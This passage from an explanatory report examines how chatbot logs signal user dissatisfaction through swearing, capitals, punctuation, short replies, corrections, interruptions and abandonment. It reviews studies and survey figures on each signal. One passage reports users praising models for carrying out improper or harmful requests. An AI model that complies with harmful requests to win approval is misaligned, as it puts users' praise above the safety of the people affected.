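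In a companion study, *Expressively Vulgar*, Cachola and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate how positive or negative vulgar tweets were. A model predicted these ratings better when it treated the vulgar words explicitly, which is an argument against deleting swear words from text before running a detector on it. How much the words reveal about a writer's mood, however, depends on the surrounding text. The ratings also came from readers and concerned the mood of a tweet, which need not be a judgement about any product.

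Insults need separate treatment from swearing because an insult has a target, while swearing may not. "My toaster follows instructions better than you" insults the chatbot but contains no word from the pattern. "Which dumbass wrote this function?" contains one, but the target may be a colleague or the user. To count insults to the chatbot, a detector has to identify whom the user is talking about, which a list of words cannot do.

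### Jokes, role-play and provocation

A joke can also be a real complaint, so removing anything followed by "lol" would discard some genuine dissatisfaction. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter who had noticed Claude Code getting worse blamed the flagging and declared themselves a former customer. The comment ends with "Seriously wtf" and then "(flagged again lol)", which is a joke about the detector. There's no evidence in the leaked code that flagging makes the replies worse, but the commenter was dissatisfied whether or not their explanation was right.

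Swearing may be especially hard to interpret when the users are programmers. Another commenter compared the chart to "WTF per minute", a measure of code quality that is a running joke among programmers. For someone who has heard that joke for years, "wtf" can be an almost neutral remark about odd code, including code the chatbot had nothing to do with.

In role-play, the evidence that the user is pretending may be many messages back. If someone has asked for a mutiny scene and is playing the first mate, "screw you, captain" is part of the game. A detector therefore needs the conversation from the beginning rather than one message at a time. Excluding role-play altogether would miss real dissatisfaction, because players often step out of character to complain, perhaps in brackets, as in "(no, the captain is supposed to be dead)".

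Копылова describes users who insult chatbots because they are curious how the chatbot will answer, where its limits are and whether it will stay polite. These users may want a calm reply to a vile message. Their insults come before anything has gone wrong, so a reviewer can check the chatbot's previous reply. If it contained no error, refusal or misunderstanding, the reviewer has less reason to read the insult as a complaint. This check is imperfect because reviewers miss errors that users notice.

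Others swear because they expect it to be recorded. One commenter on Slashdot reported expressing frustration to Claude in the hope that Anthropic would treat it as feedback, and another recalled telephone systems that put callers through to a human sooner if they swore at the hold music. These people may well be dissatisfied. But callers who know about such a system will swear when only mildly impatient, while others wait in silence, so swearing reflects knowledge of the system as well as mood. Any Claude Code user can now have that knowledge, because the leak revealed which words are counted.

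An annotator labeling a message that contains a swear word can therefore usefully ask whether the user wrote the word or pasted it, whom or what it is aimed at, what the chatbot had just done, and whether the user asks for anything to change. Software can partly answer the first question by removing quotations and pasted files before searching for swear words.

### Searchable's count of insults

In November 2026, Searchable published an analysis of how Americans talk to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It covers 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (24 Канал, 2026). Searchable sells an analytics platform, and the people who commented on the results were its heads of content and digital PR, so the analysis is partly advertising. Searchable runs none of the three chatbots, so it had to get the messages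 some other way, and people whose chats an outside company can read may not be typical.

One in three users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year, according to Searchable's report, as quoted in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026). Only 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory. The two figures are compatible because people have many opportunities to insult a chatbot in a year. If each message had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an insult, a user who sent 400 messages would have a 33 percent chance of insulting a chatbot at least once.

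Surveys differ widely on how many people are rude to AI. In Talker Research's *48 of americans think you should speak politely to ai*, 7 percent of 2,000 respondents called themselves sometimes impolite to AI. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a survey in which nearly 70 percent admitted having sworn at chatbots out of frustration. Some of the gap comes from the questions, since people who have sworn at a chatbot once can still honestly call themselves polite. In the survey TechRadar reports, 75 percent were also satisfied with their most recent interaction. If the same people answered both questions, roughly 45 percent or more had sworn at a chatbot at some point and were satisfied with their latest interaction. Whether someone has ever sworn at a chatbot is therefore a poor indicator of current dissatisfaction.

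Searchable also assigned causes to the abuse. About 52 percent of hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, got something wrong, made something up or misunderstood the request. Another 8 percent came after it had refused or lectured the user, according to 葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*. If these labels are right and don't overlap, at least 60 percent of the hostile messages expressed dissatisfaction with something the chatbot did. The figure falls to 52 percent under a definition that gives refusals their own label. The remaining messages, roughly 40 percent, may include further complaints as well as jokes and provocation. These percentages are the most encouraging evidence in Searchable's analysis for treating abuse as a signal of dissatisfaction, but the labels are judgements about why people swore, and nobody seems to have asked the users.

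The result that got the most attention was that chatbots resolved a smaller share of complaints with swearing. According to the Searchable staff quoted by 24 Канал, chatbots had resolved 31 percent of these complaints by the end of the conversation, compared with 41 percent of calm, clear corrections. They had left 35 percent of the errors unfixed after swearing and 24 percent after calm corrections. 葉 also reports a lower resolution rate with insults, 24 percent compared with 35 percent without, but these figures appear to be the two shares of unfixed errors, swapped and mislabelled.

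This doesn't show that swearing made the chatbots do worse. People swear more when a problem is hard and the chatbot has already failed several times, and hard problems are less likely to get fixed anyway. Suppose chatbots fix half of all easy problems and a fifth of hard ones, regardless of the user's tone. If 70 percent of calm complaints and 37 percent of those with swearing concern easy problems, the resolution rates would be 41 and 31 percent, the same as Searchable's.

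The comparison also mixes tone with content, because a "calm, clear correction" specifies what to change and "ffs" doesn't. Some of the swearing followed refusals, which a chatbot may have good reason not to reverse. The outcome measure could also be wrong if Searchable inferred from users' words that a problem was solved. A polite user who gets a working answer may write "thanks, that fixed it", while a furious user who also gets one may just close the window, and the log would then show one success and one failure instead of two successes.

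To separate these explanations, researchers could take conversations in which a chatbot has just made a mistake, write a correction for each, and add an insult to a random half of the corrections. In a simpler experiment with no earlier mistake, ChatGPT's 4o model answered multiple-choice questions more accurately as the prompts grew ruder (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*).

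For measuring dissatisfaction, the cause of the gap matters less than its existence. Even if swearing has no effect on a chatbot, it may mark conversations that are more likely to end with the problem unsolved, so it is sensible to read those first. Swearing does not always mean the problem went unsolved, however, since the 31 percent swore and then got what they needed.

### When a swear word is present

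A swear word raises the probability that the user is dissatisfied, by an amount that depends on how often satisfied users swear. Suppose that users are dissatisfied in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and that they swear in 5 percent of those and in 0.5 percent of the other 9,000. Swearing then appears in 50 dissatisfied conversations and 45 satisfied ones, so it raises the probability of dissatisfaction from 10 percent to 53 percent. If users instead swear in 2 percent of the satisfied conversations, perhaps because more of them swear from habit, swearing appears in 180 of those and the probability is only 22 percent. To estimate how likely a user who swears is to be dissatisfied, a company therefore has to measure how often satisfied users swear as well as how often dissatisfied users do. The rate among satisfied users varies between groups.

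A swear word is much stronger evidence of dissatisfaction when the user gives a target and a reason. "You deleted my fucking tests" is strong evidence, mostly because of "you deleted my tests". The swear word helps show how strongly the user feels, but an engineer looking for bugs could do without it. By itself, it is not evidence that the user was harmed or that the chatbot was at fault.

### When there is none

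In the first of those two examples, 9,905 conversations contain no swearing, and 950 of them are dissatisfied. The absence of swearing therefore lowers the probability of dissatisfaction only from 10 percent to 9.6 percent, because even dissatisfied users rarely swear in this example. If they swore in half of their conversations, the absence of swearing would be much stronger evidence of satisfaction, but nothing in the evidence so far suggests that they do.

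Swearing can also become rarer for reasons unrelated to the product. On 12 November 2026, a new usage policy for Claude took effect that prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", as quoted by NEWStalk 870. An occasional "wtf" is neither sustained nor cruel, but some users will avoid swearing to be safe. If the "f***s" chart showed a fall that month, it could be because Claude Code had improved or because users were swearing less to comply with the policy.

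## Reading capitals, punctuation and short replies

Most messages to a chatbot contain no swear words, but every message has a length, and most contain some capitals or punctuation. A detector can therefore use these signals for users who never swear. They are harder to interpret than swearing because people often use capitals, full stops and short sentences for reasons unrelated to mood.

### Capitals

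People usually read a message in capitals as shouting, and chat logs provide some evidence for this. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, reports that frustrated messages "often use emphatic capitalization", repetition or escalating negation. Such messages were also among the strongest signs that a student would stop engaging. But only one of the study's eight examples contains emphatic capitals ("THis IS NOT rght"), and others are as plain as "ur wrong". Even if capitals are common in frustrated messages, users may usually type them for other reasons.

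On Twitter, capitals seem to go with happiness at least as often as with anger. Heath (2018), in *Interpretations of Non-standard Capitalization on Twitter*, took 30 tweets written wholly or partly in capitals and made a second version of each with normal capitalization. Twenty-three people each saw one version of every tweet and rated how happy, sad and angry the writer was. Ten of the original tweets scored above 60 out of 100 for happiness, four for anger and none for sadness. Capitals raised the average happiness rating of the ten happy tweets from 67.75 to 75.06, but made almost no difference to the anger rating of the four angry ones (69.27 against 68.77). Heath chose the happy tweets because their capitalized versions had scored high, which probably exaggerates the increase in happiness a little. Four angry tweets are also too few to rule out an effect on anger.

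Heath was testing a suggestion by the linguist Michele Zappavigna that capitals and repeated exclamation marks both strengthen whatever feeling the words express. If that's right, they say something about how strongly a user feels but not whether the user is pleased. Other capitals express no feeling at all. Here are five invented messages, with the results of a detector that flags any message in which at least half the letters are capitals:

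| Message | Letters in capitals | Flag? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "IT STILL DOESN'T WORK" | 100% | Yes | Complaint |
| "IT WORKS, YOU GENIUS" | 100% | Yes | Delight |
| "SELECT name FROM users" | 53% | Yes | Code for searching a database |
| "Is the NASA PDF in the USA folder?" | 42% | No | Acronyms |
| "Do NOT change the headings" | 18% | No | Emphasis on one instruction |

Software can remove code and known acronyms before counting, but it can't tell the first two messages apart without analyzing their wording. The message about headings might be the most useful one to an engineer. It is a correction if the chatbot has just changed the headings, and a precaution if the conversation has just begun. Heath left single words in capitals out of the experiment because they seemed to work differently from whole messages in capitals, so a detector should count them separately. Some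 people type everything in capitals, perhaps because they spend their workday filling in forms that require it, so their capitals don't help a detector interpret any particular message.

### Full stops and exclamation marks

A full stop at the end of a text message has a reputation for hostility. In *Texting insincerely* (2016), Gunraj, Drumm-Hewitt and colleagues, psychologists at Binghamton University, found that students rated one-word text replies as less sincere when they ended with a full stop, while in handwritten notes it made no difference. According to Pacific Standard's *OMG! In Text Messages, Punctuation Conveys Meaning*, the study used 126 students and 16 short exchanges. In each exchange, someone answered an invitation ("Dave gave me his extra tickets. Wanna come?") with one word, such as "Yeah" or "Yeah.", and the students rated the answer's sincerity from one to seven.

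The researchers called the effect "modest". Lumley (2015), in *#!;@? punctuation*, made fun of headlines that reported the direction of the effect without its size, and drew the two sets of ratings as bell curves to show how large the effect was.

Later experiments mostly agree that readers respond less favourably to full stops. In *Is the period really “pissed”?* (2025), readers rated messages with a full stop more negatively, but the full stop made no significant difference in long messages. That exception matters for chatbots, because many users write to them in full paragraphs. In *Using punctuation as a marker of sincerity and affective convergence during texting* (2017), Reynolds, Casarotto and colleagues gave 19 students a simulated texting partner who favoured either full stops or exclamation marks. The students rated the conversations with full stops as less sincere, but the study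 had no plain version for comparison, so the exclamation marks could have produced the whole difference.

Exclamation marks seem to make messages friendlier. *Text messages that end in a period seen as less sincere* (2015) reports a Binghamton study in which readers took a reply with an exclamation mark as more sincere. In *Sarcasm and emoticons*, an exclamation mark made readers' ratings more positive, from 4.3 to 4.5, even for criticism, while an ellipsis had no effect. A run of exclamation marks may work differently from a single one, but a detector that treats every exclamation mark as a sign of anger will misclassify many friendly users.

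The largest reported effect comes from Poirier, Cook and Klin (2025), in *Read. This. Slowly*. They showed 80 students text conversations containing a frustrated or disgusted message of three or four words, either with a full stop after every word ("No. Just. Go") or with none. The full stops raised the rated emotion by about a third of a point, from 5.13 to 5.45 on a seven-point scale. Poirier and colleagues describe this as a very large effect, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference divided by a standard deviation) of 1.16. That figure comes from comparing the 20 messages, so it shows that the effect was consistent across messages. Comparing the 80 readers instead gives a *d* of about 0.52. The messages were clearly negative even without the full stops, so the experiment doesn't show that full stops can make a neutral message look frustrated.

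In a second experiment, sending each word as a separate text had a similar but smaller effect (5.89 against 5.65), but putting each word on its own line within one text had no significant effect. A company that joins a user's consecutive messages before analyzing them would therefore erase a cue that readers respond to.

All of these experiments measured readers' reactions, which may differ from what writers mean. In *What's the Point?*, Albritton (2022) asked 41 students in 2013 to text a response to four imagined situations. The students used final full stops most often when consoling a friend who had not got a job (11 of 34 messages), compared with 3 of 37 messages when congratulating a friend. A full stop after "I'm sorry" probably shows seriousness, or just a habit of writing correctly. Language Log's *Aggressive periods and the popularity of linguistics* quotes the linguist Mark Liberman,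 whose teenage son found many of his father's texts harsh because they routinely ended with a full stop.

People who know each other usually read the tone of each other's messages correctly. Pollmann and Roos found this in *I get u* by comparing senders' and receivers' ratings of real texts and emails between such people. An annotator reading a chat log doesn't know the user and has to guess at the user's habits. If annotators think full stops are cold, the output of a detector trained on their labels will match those labels even when they are wrong about users who simply punctuate properly.

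None of these experiments involved a chatbot. Celia Klin, who led the original research, says in a Binghamton University release that the relationship between two texters and the formality of the exchange should affect how they read punctuation. Someone asking a chatbot about a tax form may be writing as formally as they would to the tax office. Phones also add some punctuation automatically, and transcription software adds nearly all the punctuation in dictated messages.

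### Short replies

A curt reply can be a sign of anger, and readers tend to see short messages as cold. In *Is the period really "pissed"?*, readers rated short and medium-length messages more negatively. Fang, Zhang and Maglio (2024) found in *How the use of texting abbreviations affects impression management* that abbreviations make a texter seem less sincere because they suggest less effort. The effect held whether or not the two people were close, and for both younger and older participants.

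People have little reason to show a chatbot that they are making an effort. Typing "SHORTER" or "next" is a normal way to command a machine, much as people type two or three words into a search engine. A short reply may also come from someone typing on a phone, or from someone who got the right answer and has nothing to add. Norms of directness also differ between cultures.

The best evidence on short replies comes from speech. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) studied telephone calls in which an automated voice agent checks on eye patients after treatment. About 59 percent of what the patients said came in turns of one or two words, compared with 13 percent in a standard collection of acted emotional speech. The researchers used low satisfaction ratings and remarks about not wanting to talk to a machine to pick calls likely to contain frustration from a pool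 of more than 2,000. Three annotators listened to six calls and labeled each turn as frustrated, not frustrated or inconclusive, and the majority label counted. The researchers drew 75 frustrated turns and 75 others from these calls, then added 564 turns from 24 more calls that one annotator had labeled.

In the 24 added calls, users were frustrated in 11.5 percent of all turns but in only 6.7 percent of one-word turns. A rule that treats short replies as a sign of annoyance would have found frustration less often there than picking turns at random, presumably because most one-word replies were answers to yes-or-no questions.

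Short replies can still express frustration. In one call, the agent asks about pain and the patient says "No." Eighteen turns later, the agent begins to recite a summary and the patient says "No." again. The annotators labeled the first "No." not frustrated and the second frustrated. A detector given only the patient's word has to label both the same way.

Michael and colleagues tested five language models that can take either audio or text. Given the transcript, every model missed nearly all the frustrated one-word turns. Audio helped some models, but only if the researchers told them to listen to how the patient was speaking:

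| Input and instruction | Model | Frustrated one-word turns found, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, judge the words | Each of the five models | 3 or 4 |
| Audio, judge the delivery | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 |
| Audio, judge the delivery | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 |
| Audio, judge the delivery | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 |
| Audio, same general instruction as for text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro made 23 correct flags and 77 false ones, a precision of 23 percent. Across turns of all lengths, audio improved the two Gemini 2.5 models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity, by 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.0 to 7.5, so it may not have helped overall. But it did change which turns the models missed. Of the turns that both models consistently labeled calm, 13.0 percent were frustrated when the models had read the transcript, compared with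 6.9 percent when they had listened for delivery. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse with audio than with text, so a company can't assume that an upgrade will make better use of audio.

*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) reports a similar weakness in eight models tested on synthetic speech. Seven detected strong acted anger, but none reported mild frustration in a voice unless the words expressed it too.

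Missing sound may not explain all of this, because the annotators could also listen to the surrounding turns, whereas the models in the main tests got each turn alone. The second "No." may have seemed frustrated partly because the agent was reciting a summary. But when the researchers also gave three of the models the agent's preceding words, the transcript versions still found only 3 to 5 of the 21 frustrated one-word turns in the first six calls, up from 2. The evidence for audio is also limited, because a single call contained 12 of those 21 turns, and the audio versions found only one or two of the other nine.

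The labels are fairly consistent. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.67 to 0.78, and all three annotators agreed on 75.0 percent of one-word turns, almost as often as on turns of eleven words or more (78.8 percent). Ang and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, had found short answers hard to judge. But nobody asked the patients how they felt, so the study shows that transcripts miss what listeners hear, which isn't necessarily what the patients felt.

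Annoyance may be somewhat easier to detect in typed chats than in call transcripts. A caller can express annoyance through tone alone, which a transcript doesn't capture, but someone typing knows that only the text will arrive and may put more of it into words. Even so, a reader can't tell from a typed "No." alone whether the person was annoyed.

### Comparing users with themselves

Because people's habits differ so much, it makes sense to compare a message with the same user's earlier messages instead of with a fixed threshold. A four-word message ("fix the login test") is normal for a user who always writes four words, but short for one who usually writes about forty. One way to measure the change is log₂(words in this message ÷ median words in the user's earlier messages), which is 0 when the length is typical and falls by 1 each time the message length halves.

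| | Length of earlier messages | New message | Rule: flag under five words | Change score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse user | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | Flag, like every earlier message | 0 |
| Talkative user | 38, 42, 36, 44 | 4 | Flag | −3.3 |

The fixed rule doesn't distinguish between these users, and it keeps flagging the terse one. The change score flags only the talkative one, but it should also account for how much a user's message length normally varies. Someone whose earlier messages had 3, 77, 4 and 76 words also has a median of 40, so a four-word message would score −3.3 even though it is ordinary for them. A simple safeguard is to flag a message only if it is also shorter than nearly all of that user's earlier ones. The same comparison works for capitals and punctuation, and it would not have flagged Liberman, whose full stops were routine.

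A change in length doesn't reveal its cause. The talkative user's four words could be "no, still not right" or "thanks, that works perfectly". The score can flag the message, but someone still has to read it. There is also little evidence yet that earlier messages help a detector. When Michael and colleagues gave their models up to six of the patient's preceding turns, accuracy on transcripts rose by only about two percentage points. The test didn't use those turns to calculate a baseline, and doing so might work better.

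There are also cases where the comparison breaks down:

- **First messages.** A new user has no earlier messages. The company could use other users' average instead, but that brings back the fixed threshold. A baseline from two or three messages isn't much better.
- **Changes of task.** Someone who writes forty words to explain a cover letter may need only four to ask for a capital city. Messages also tend to get shorter within a task, because the first one explains the job and later ones adjust the result. Comparing opening messages with opening messages helps, but the software has to know when a new task begins, and the Alexa annotators could hardly agree on that.
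- **New devices.** A user who moves from a laptop to a phone may write less, and one who starts dictating may write more, with punctuation chosen by the software. If the log records the device, the company can keep a separate baseline for each.
- **Lasting dissatisfaction.** The terse user may have given up on explaining things months ago. A baseline built from unhappy messages makes unhappiness look normal.

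The comparison wouldn't have helped with the eye patient either. The second "No." was exactly as long as the first.

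## Reading what users do next: rephrasing, correcting and leaving

Logs also record whether users ask again after an answer, correct it, stop the chatbot, undo its work or leave. These actions seem to be stronger evidence of dissatisfaction than capitals or full stops because they depend less on how a person habitually types. Most of them also take some effort, but effort alone doesn't show dissatisfaction, since people also put effort into conversations that are going well.

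### Asking again and correcting

Someone who gets a bad answer often rephrases the question or says what was wrong. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sort such reactions, along with praise, into five types. They found 101 examples in 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 language models. The last column adds a common innocent cause for each negative type and a reason not to take praise at face value.

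| Type | Example | Cases | Rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 | The user has thought of a better request. |
| Point out an error and correct it | "No. I wanted you to..." | 18 | The user has added a new wish. |
| Point out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 | The user is mistaken, or is testing the chatbot. |
| Ask for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 | The user is curious. |
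| Positive feedback | "Thank you" | 9 | The user is being polite. |

Users rarely praise a chatbot, probably because correcting it can get them a better answer and thanking it doesn't. A lack of thanks is therefore weak evidence of dissatisfaction. The negative feedback types come from earlier research on how users respond to system errors. Users often rephrase after an error, but rephrasing alone doesn't show that an error occurred.

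A repeated request is most convincing as a sign of dissatisfaction when the log shows what went wrong in between. *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, by Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues, gives the example of someone using a voice assistant to find a hotel. The assistant mishears "go back to first hotel" and loses track of the search, so the user has to ask for cheap hotels in Mountain View again. Without a visible failure like this, a repeated request may just mean the user wants more of the same.

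Users' own labels show how easily a reader can misjudge such messages. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT responses that dissatisfied them. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them, and wrote "5 more". The user had marked the list as dissatisfying, although the follow-up looks like enthusiasm. Another user, who asked for an Instagram bio and then typed "SHORTER", had also marked the response as dissatisfying. A Japanese user told ChatGPT "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television" (in translation) but had not marked its response.

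In the English conversations, 17.8 percent of the 824 user messages followed a response that the user had marked. The best detector that saw only the user's message had an average precision across thresholds of 33.1 percent, compared with 17.8 percent for random guessing. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9 percent with the message alone but 19.9 percent when it also had the preceding response, perhaps because it misclassified ordinary changes of topic as complaints. Adding the same user's previous message raised one method's score from 20.0 to 32.8 percent, which gives some support to comparing a user's messages with their earlier ones. The gain mostly disappeared in much smaller samples of Polish, Spanish and Japanese.

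### When nearly every message counts as feedback

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, applied the same five types more thoroughly, labeling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Seventy-five came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many people were trying out models, and 34 from WildChat, where people got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. Two of the researchers labeled the same set of about 54 conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether the feedback was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 on the exact type.

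| Position of the user's message | Counted as feedback in LMSYS | Counted as feedback in WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Very little of this feedback was positive. But a label that fits 85 of 86 messages can't separate dissatisfied users from satisfied ones. It mostly shows that the conversation is still going. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user receives a chart and writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" They take this to imply that the chart did not fully satisfy the request. That's true in the sense that a labeled axis would have improved the chart, but the user may have thought it was a good start and moved on to the next detail. Annotators can agree on how to label such a message even if the label partly measures how many steps a job takes.

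Other papers use narrower categories. *WildFeedback* (2024) separates refinements of a request from feedback, defined as a comment or judgement on the previous response. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study of how to simulate users of coding agents, counts only pushback, meaning that the user corrects the agent, interrupts it, or redirects it because of what it did. It excludes next steps, answers to the agent's questions, requests for an explanation, and information the agent could not have had. Applying this rule requires considering what the agent had just done, not only the user's tone. The y-axis message would probably count as a correction if the user had originally asked for labeled axes, and as a next step otherwise.

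Users often push back even when the work is going well. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users of Claude Code pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, yet a language model rated 87.5 percent of all sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, and human annotators gave similar ratings to a sample of 100 sessions. A likely reason, given in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and refine it as they see what the agent produces.

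Corrections are more informative when the agents being compared do the same tasks. In *SWE-Together* (2026), simulated users work with different agents on tasks taken from real coding sessions, and the agents that performed better needed far fewer corrections. A company comparing two versions of an agent could do something similar. A count from ordinary logs would also reflect which version got the harder jobs.

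Automatic detection adds more errors. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the messages, and it detected feedback of any kind with a precision of 61 percent and a recall of 36 percent. But the same results imply that 67 percent of the messages contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would give a precision of 67 percent. The paper's separate scores for positive, negative and absent feedback are inconsistent with these results, because their averages imply that about 75 percent of messages contained no feedback. On those scores, the detector had a precision of 30 percent and a recall of 58 percent for negative feedback, which is only slightly better than chance. A newer model would probably do better, but the category it detects would still include requests for axis labels.

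A model can also report complaints that users never made. Tang and colleagues used a model to extract episodes of pushback from 20,574 coding sessions, and a second check kept only 53.9 percent of the episodes. One common error was to flag agent behavior that the model classed as bad, even though the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction.

### Praise, complaints and training

Liu and colleagues also used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of users' requests, taking from each dataset 1,000 that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 at random. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic, though many of the requests the tool flagged as toxic were not. When the researchers read the requests that led to praise, they found that users tended to praise a model when it did not refuse an improper request, and that some praised it to encourage it to perform harmful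 tasks. This is another reason not to treat approval as a sign that no harm occurred. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of responses and were about as common before praise as before complaints, so they explain little of the negative feedback in these logs.

To find out whether models could learn from complaints, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new versions of responses that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or with the complaint in view. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations at a time. For comparison, they trained the same models on new responses to random requests. The table gives the results for WildChat on MT-Bench, which has fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. Higher scores are better.

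| Responses used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, written from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, written from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that led to complaints, written using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

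Of the three kinds of training in the table, using the complaints produced the best scores on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. Results with the LMSYS conversations were similar, except that Mistral also did slightly worse on MT-Bench. A simpler method encouraged praised responses and discouraged criticised ones, without using what the user had said. Vicuna did worse on WildBench with this method than with no training.

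Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives an example that fits this explanation. A user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model trained on that exchange might give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. In the paper's data, a language model classified only 47.9 percent of the negative feedback as applicable to everyone who made the same request.

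Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback that does apply to everyone is a better signal than Liu and colleagues' results suggest. In 1,000 real cases, a large model's revisions fixed the problem 89 percent of the time with the feedback and 70 percent without it. A small model's revisions did so 53 and 26 percent of the time. When only the large model's revision with feedback had fixed the problem, a language model judge preferred it just 34 percent of the time, so automatic scoring may have hidden real improvements in Liu and colleagues' study. However, it is to be expected that a model addresses a complaint more often after reading it. The experiments also involved no training, and on real conversations the automatic check for a fix agreed only weakly with a human's (kappa 0.24).

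### Stopping, undoing and asking for a human

Users may interrupt an agent because it is going wrong, but also for reasons that don't suggest dissatisfaction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by their apparent reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent, the user had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7 percent they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5 percent the requirements had changed. Experienced users interrupted in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users, probably because they approve fewer steps in advance and step in when needed. A rising interruption rate could therefore mean only that users are gaining experience.

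Undoing an agent's edits is a more direct form of rejection, but a chat log may not show it. Tang and colleagues point out that developers can silently reject code or fix it themselves. Baumann and colleagues linked the sessions to the code that developers finally saved. Only 59.4 percent of the agents' code survived, and developers deleted about 30 percent. They may have disliked the deleted code, or they may have needed it only for an experiment. Keeping code doesn't prove satisfaction either. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the saved code, 65.0 percent survived, perhaps because users checked it less carefully. That would be a problem for anyone who rewards a model when its edits persist.

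Pressing a button to regenerate an answer is a rejection if the user wanted one correct answer, but someone who wants names for a cat may press it five times and like all five lists. Asking for a human often follows a failure, but some people ask before the chatbot has tried anything, and others need something only staff can authorise, such as a refund. Even repeated refusals can occur without dissatisfaction, since a caller who says "no" to three appointment times may just be busy.

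Long conversations can be a sign of dissatisfaction because every failed attempt adds another exchange. Walker and colleagues could therefore count turns against the system when evaluating telephone timetable services, where callers only want a train time. But someone writing a novel with a chatbot may return for hundreds of messages because the writing is going well.

### Leaving

Leaving is especially hard to interpret because the user writes nothing. Search companies used to treat it as a bad sign if someone typed a query, clicked on nothing and didn't search again. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) describes an important exception called good abandonment, in which the user leaves because the results page itself contains the answer, such as a weather forecast or an exchange rate.

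Li and colleagues sampled abandoned queries from Google's logs for one week in autumn 2008, with 1,000 per type of device in China and 400 in each of the other countries. They then judged which queries a results page could have answered:

| Country | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper limits, because the researchers judged the queries before looking at the results. They then found that the results pages clearly or possibly met the user's need in an average of 70 percent of these mobile cases and 56 percent of the PC cases. They could not ask the searchers, and they admit that their judgements could be wrong in either direction. One of the researchers, watching a basketball game, had searched for "iupui" to find out which university that was. The results page gave the name, so he left satisfied.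 The team would have assumed from the log alone that he wanted the university's website.

*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked searchers why they left, in some cases as they were leaving. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments was unrelated to either satisfaction or dissatisfaction. A company that counts every departure as a failure will therefore misjudge some users who got what they wanted and some who presumably had to leave for other reasons.

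Good abandonment may be even more common with chatbots, because they are built to answer within the conversation. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol and leaves after one reply probably got the answer, while someone who leaves after a third failed correction probably didn't. Students in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* were more likely to stop after expressing frustration. What happened just before a user left is therefore more informative than the departure itself. Data on reading behavior can also help when the user says nothing. For voice assistants on phones, Kiseleva and colleagues predicted satisfaction with 71 percent accuracy from clicks and queries, and with 81 percent when they added signals such as touch gestures and what was visible on the screen.

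One further piece of data would often help to tell the likeliest causes apart:

| Signal | Dissatisfied cause | Innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rewording a request | The answer missed the point. | The user wants more, or has a better idea. | Whether the last answer met the request as first worded |
| Correcting the answer | The chatbot made a mistake. | The user has added a requirement. | Whether the requirement was in the original request |
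| Regenerating | The answer was poor. | The user wants several options. | Which versions the user copied or kept |
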